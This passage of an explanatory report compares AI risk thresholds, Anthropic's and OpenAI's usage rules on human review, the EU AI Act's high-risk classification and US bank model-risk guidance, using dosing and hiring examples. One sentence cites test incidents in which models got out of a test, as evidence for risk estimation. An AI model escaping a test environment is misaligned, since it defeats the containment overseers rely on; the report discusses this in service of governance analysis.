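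The survey has limits. It didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied they were. Schuett also co-wrote the proposal to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. The experts answered more than a year before the first of the test incidents, and some may have changed their minds since.

The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute discussed the same questions with AI companies and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's summary, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants agreed that thresholds involve value judgments, which a precise number can hide. They wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to help set the thresholds.

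*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to democratic institutions. It draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis and thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with calculating the risks. The paper also criticizes people for discussing AI safety without specifying what a system is for. That criticism suits the paper's subject, military AI, because an army can say how it will use what it buys, but the criticism is harder to apply to a general-purpose model.

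### Can anyone estimate the risk?

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Koessler and colleagues largely accept this. Estimation is hard partly because companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might attack and how. A company that wants to release a model can also choose favourable assumptions. The capability threshold, like a failure rate for safeguards, depends heavily on a guess about the number of attackers. If there were 100 groups instead of ten, the threshold in the example would allow the model to at most double each group's chance.

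At the OECD discussion, some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The comparison is only partly useful, because nuclear engineers could test pumps and valves separately and combine the results into an estimate for a whole plant, and a language model doesn't divide into parts like that. Attackers also look for new ways to make a model fail, which isn't how valves fail.

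Koessler and colleagues argue more convincingly that companies already make this judgment every time they release a model, but don't state it. Developers can also improve their estimates by having different experts estimate each step towards an attack separately, and by recording near misses and smaller harms. The test incidents are evidence of this kind, because they show how often a model got out of a test and what it did next.

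Even a very uncertain estimate can sometimes show whether a risk is above or below the limit. Suppose the limit is one in 100,000 a year and the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. Whichever expert is right, the risk is below the limit if the estimates range from one in a billion to one in a million, and above it if they range from one in 10,000 to one in ten. Someone has to decide how to handle the uncertainty, as OpenAI did with Astra, only when the range includes the limit.

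## Rules that attach to the use of a general-purpose model

Using a language model to sort job applications won't come near a threshold for pathogens or sabotage, because every current model can read a CV. Whether an employer may use one to reject applicants depends on rules about that use, some in the developer's terms for customers and others in the law.

### Anthropic's conditions for high-risk uses

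Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses the company's models, including through another firm's product. The current version, which took effect on November 12, 2026, sets extra requirements for recommendations in eleven areas: law, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and disputes. Customers may not use the models to make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice.

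In the eleven areas, a qualified person with the authority to change a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone receives it as advice or carries it out. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, plus a licence if the law requires one, and remains responsible for the result. The customer must also tell the individual concerned that AI was involved.

Because of the word "meaningfully", deployment A of the dosing assistant meets the requirement and deployment B doesn't, although medical device rules put the two in the same category. In both deployments, the hospital would have to tell patients about the assistant, but Anthropic doesn't explain how to do this when a patient is unconscious.

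Deployment C comes under new rules for hardware that acts on a model's output without human approval. They cover six kinds of action, including giving a person a drug or adjusting the dose. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic fails. The equipment, or a controller independent of the model's output, must enforce any safety limits, including limits on dose. This is the functional safety engineers' cage, but Anthropic doesn't specify how reliable it must be.

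The text is ambiguous about deployment C, because it also lists adjusting a dose as a medical recommendation, which needs review before anyone acts on it. A pump that waited for review would no longer be deployment C. Since the hardware rules apply only where nobody approves the action, Anthropic presumably means to allow C under those rules.

### Exceptions, and the guidance for agents

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited these requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. A firm that sold ranked lists of applicants to employers could have argued that they didn't apply to it. The new version drops that limit. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications, but dropping the limit could impose new duties on many business customers.

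Customers don't need a review for related work in which the model provides general information, writes internal summaries that aren't the final recommendation, carries out a decision that a person has already made, or applies a fixed rule without any judgment about the individual.

Where the law permits, Anthropic also waives the review for four kinds of decision that are wholly favourable to the individual: paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a health service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. This is sensible given who bears the consequences of an error, since the insurer that chose the model loses money if a claim is wrongly paid, while the patient loses money if one is wrongly refused. Hiring isn't on the list, perhaps because giving one applicant an interview often means denying one to another.

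Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists misuses of agents, such as mass surveillance, phishing sites, click farming and unauthorised payments, but sets no standard for how reliably an agent must do a permitted job. Anthropic's main usage policy makes customers responsible for everything their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems.

### OpenAI's rule on automation

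OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bans the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers actions that materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. OpenAI lists twelve areas as examples, including employment, credit, housing and medicine.

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in a copy printed in November 2025, banned automating high-stakes "decisions". The new wording also covers actions, transactions and submissions. This suits the growing use of models to take actions, because an agent that files a form or moves money might not be making a decision in the ordinary sense.

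OpenAI doesn't define human review or require the reviewer to be qualified, to have the authority to reject the output or to examine it meaningfully, so deployment B is more likely to pass under its rule than under Anthropic's. Deployment C is less likely to pass because nobody reviews the doses before the pump runs. The hospital would need an exception from OpenAI or would have to argue that a nurse watching the pump counts as human review. A hospital could therefore need permission for C from one vendor but not the other, even if their models made the same errors.

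OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) had earlier set similar rules for the agent's users. It barred them from automating stock trading and from making automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing without "human involvement".

Neither OpenAI's rules nor Anthropic's fit well when a patient asks a chatbot for an antibiotic dose. OpenAI bars customers from offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, but a patient typing into ChatGPT isn't offering a tool to anyone. Anthropic's rule, read literally, requires a professional to check the dose before the patient relies on it, and no professional is there to do so.

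### What evidence the companies ask for

Neither policy requires test results before a customer starts using the model, and neither sets a maximum error rate or a minimum catch rate. If customers connect its models to hardware, Anthropic tells them to assess what could go wrong, whom it could harm and how much control they keep, but it doesn't require them to submit the assessment.

The companies mostly enforce their rules after the fact. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic used to act when it learned of a violation and can now act when it suspects one. That makes it easier to stop a customer whose requests look wrong. But a pharmacist's two-second approval happens in the hospital's software, so Anthropic would probably learn of it only if somebody complained.

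Both companies approve some uses individually. Anthropic runs application programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences customers who want adjusted safeguards. OpenAI may make exceptions to certain rules after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. An exception covers only the approved use and conditions, so it somewhat resembles an Agent Reliability Profile. OpenAI could ask for a measured error rate before granting one, but an employer who promises to have a person review the results doesn't need an exception.

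### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarizes the European Union's AI Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Developers of the most capable models, which the law identifies partly by the computing power used to train them, have extra duties concerning "systemic risk".

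Those duties stay largely within the developer's organization. Under the code of practice for general-purpose models, the developer assigns four responsibilities to its own people. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An employer who later builds a hiring tool on the model has no part in that allocation.

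The hiring tool falls under the other track, which classifies systems by use. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain EU product safety laws, as medical devices are. It can also be high-risk because it is used in an area listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring.

The product route would cover the dosing assistant. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, its maker couldn't avoid this by calling it a "performance optimiser" if its failure could realistically create a physical hazard.

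### Article 6(3), step by step

Some systems in the listed areas do only minor work, and Article 6(3) lets their makers treat them as not high-risk. For a recruitment tool, the test goes roughly as follows:

1. The maker checks whether the system profiles people. If it does, the exemption isn't available. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict performance at work.
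2. The maker checks whether the system does one of four limited jobs. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a common format. It may improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of interview notes. It may detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, as long as it doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review. Or it may do preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating certificates.
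3. The maker judges whether the system poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This includes asking whether it materially influences the outcome of a decision.
4. If the system passes, the maker documents the reasoning and registers the system in an EU database.

The maker applies the test to its own product. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept it, so outsiders can at least find out which makers have claimed the exemption.

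The European Commission explains its reading of Article 6 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out on May 19 and were still a draft in early December. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation by a month to July 23 and promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

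In the draft, the Commission treats the exemption as narrow, especially for agents. Suppose one agent formats CVs, another scores them and a third sends the rejections. The formatting agent might qualify for the exemption by itself, but the Commission would judge the three as a single system, which would not qualify.

### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on July 24, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. The rules will apply on those dates even if the technical standards are not ready, although the Commission had wanted to link the dates to the standards' completion.

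Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules for listed uses will cover a system already on the market by December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch its hiring tool in November 2027. Tools built on language models change often, so how long such a tool stays exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a substantial modification.

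### One hiring tool in three roles

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for a job and can interview 50 people. It could use the same model in three ways. As a preparatory aid, the model puts every CV into the same format and a recruiter reads them all. As a recommender, the model ranks the applicants and the recruiter chooses whom to interview. As an automatic rejecter, the model emails rejections to the bottom 950 without human review.

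| Role | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's policy | EU AI Act, once the rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory aid | No review required | Allowed | Probably not high-risk |
| Recommender | Allowed with meaningful review by a qualified person, and disclosure | Allowed with human review | High-risk |
| Automatic rejecter | Barred, unless it only applies a fixed rule | Barred without human review | High-risk, but not banned |

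The preparatory aid gets lighter treatment only if it doesn't judge applicants. Ranking them doesn't qualify, even if a recruiter makes the final choice, because Anthropic names ranking candidates as a high-risk use and EU law treats ranking people by how well they would do the job as profiling. A summary could also lose the lighter treatment if the model added each applicant's strengths and weaknesses. Even a formatting tool can do harm by leaving out a degree, and under the Commission's draft, an administrative recruitment tool stays out of the high-risk class only if it doesn't limit access to jobs or cause discrimination.

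If a recruiter reads only the top 50 of 1,000 applications ranked by the recommender, the tool automatically rejects the other 950 applicants. Anthropic's rule covers rejecting and screening applicants as well as advancing them, so the recruiter should review those 950 too. At two minutes each, that would take about 32 hours, and few employers who bought the tool to save time will want to do it.

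Another OpenAI rule could prohibit the recommender even if the recruiter is diligent. The rule bars customers from evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including through profiling. Ranking applicants by years of experience is probably acceptable, but scoring their conscientiousness from cover letters looks much more like what OpenAI means to forbid.

Automatic rejection is sometimes allowed. If a job legally requires a nursing licence, a program could reject applicants without one, because the decision doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The model could also send rejections that a recruiter has already decided on.

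The AI Act puts the recommender and the rejecter in the same class, whereas the device regulators' table ranks software that treats a patient above software that guides a clinician. The Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and warns about over-reliance on their output, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Data protection law separately restricts important decisions that are fully automated, so an employer in the EU who complied with the AI Act might still be unable to use the rejecter.

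### Accuracy without a pass mark

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently. The maker must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. That is more than either company asks, but the Act doesn't give an accuracy figure for recruitment or any other use. Technical standards might make the requirement more precise.

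A single accuracy figure would be of little use to an employer. If 20 of 1,000 applicants are well suited to the job, a model that rejects everybody is right 98% of the time. The employer needs to know how many of the 20 the model rejected, but it usually can't find out because it never sees rejected applicants at work. By contrast, a hospital can usually find out afterwards whether a dose was wrong.

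The employer could have a recruiter read a random sample of the 950 rejected applications. But if the model had wrongly rejected five of the 20, a sample of 100 would miss all five about 57% of the time. So the employer would have to combine results from many vacancies, and the recruiter would have to judge the applications without seeing the model's scores.

An Agent Reliability Profile wouldn't fill this gap because Hsu and colleagues leave fairness outside its scope. An agent could stay within its permissions and hand over to a person at the right moments, yet still rank one group of applicants too low every time.

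### Developer or deployer

An employer that uses a general-purpose model knows the job and the applicants but can't inspect how the developer trained the model, and the developer doesn't know how the employer will use it. Anthropic's policy deals with this by making the reviewer responsible for the accuracy of the result and the customer responsible for its agents.

EU law may return some of that responsibility to the developer. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which authorities would judge from its documentation, examples and marketing as well as its terms of service. According to Paul Weiss's account of the draft guidelines, a developer can't rely on a blanket ban on high-risk uses in its terms if its other materials make such a use feasible and foreseeable. The developer has to exclude those uses "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all of its materials.

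Anthropic allows its product to be used to rank job applicants, with conditions. On a strict reading of the draft guidelines, those conditions would be evidence that Anthropic foresees this use, and could bring the product under the high-risk rules. But a company that consistently banned the use would stay outside them. The final guidelines may deal with this differently, but a rule would be a poor one if it discouraged developers from telling employers how to use a model more safely.

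The employer can also take on a developer's duties. A business that configures or fine-tunes a general-purpose model for a listed use may give it a new intended purpose and so become the "provider" of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's obligations. It would then be responsible for the accuracy of a model that another company trained and can change. The Commission planned separate guidelines on how responsibility is divided among the companies involved.

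Supervision also depends on who built the tool. Under the 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office alone supervises a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. If a model developer sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. If a start-up built an identical tool on the same model, a national authority would normally supervise it.

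### American banks and SR 26-2

American bank supervisors have long expected banks to manage model risk, the danger of losses and bad decisions from models that are wrong or misused. Their April 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, does not cover generative or agentic AI, although it was a natural place to say what evidence a bank should have before it lets an AI agent act.

A bank can therefore use this guidance if it scores loan applicants with a conventional statistical model, but not if it uses a language model. Lending and consumer protection laws still apply in the second case, but if the language model is Claude, the most specific instruction to have a qualified person review each loan refusal may come from Anthropic's terms of use.

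Hsu and colleagues think the exclusion has made it harder for supervisors to discuss agents' risks with banks, compare deployments or notice outliers. They also warn that if an agent causes serious harm before a shared framework exists, regulators will probably respond with rules too coarse to distinguish a risky deployment from a useful one.
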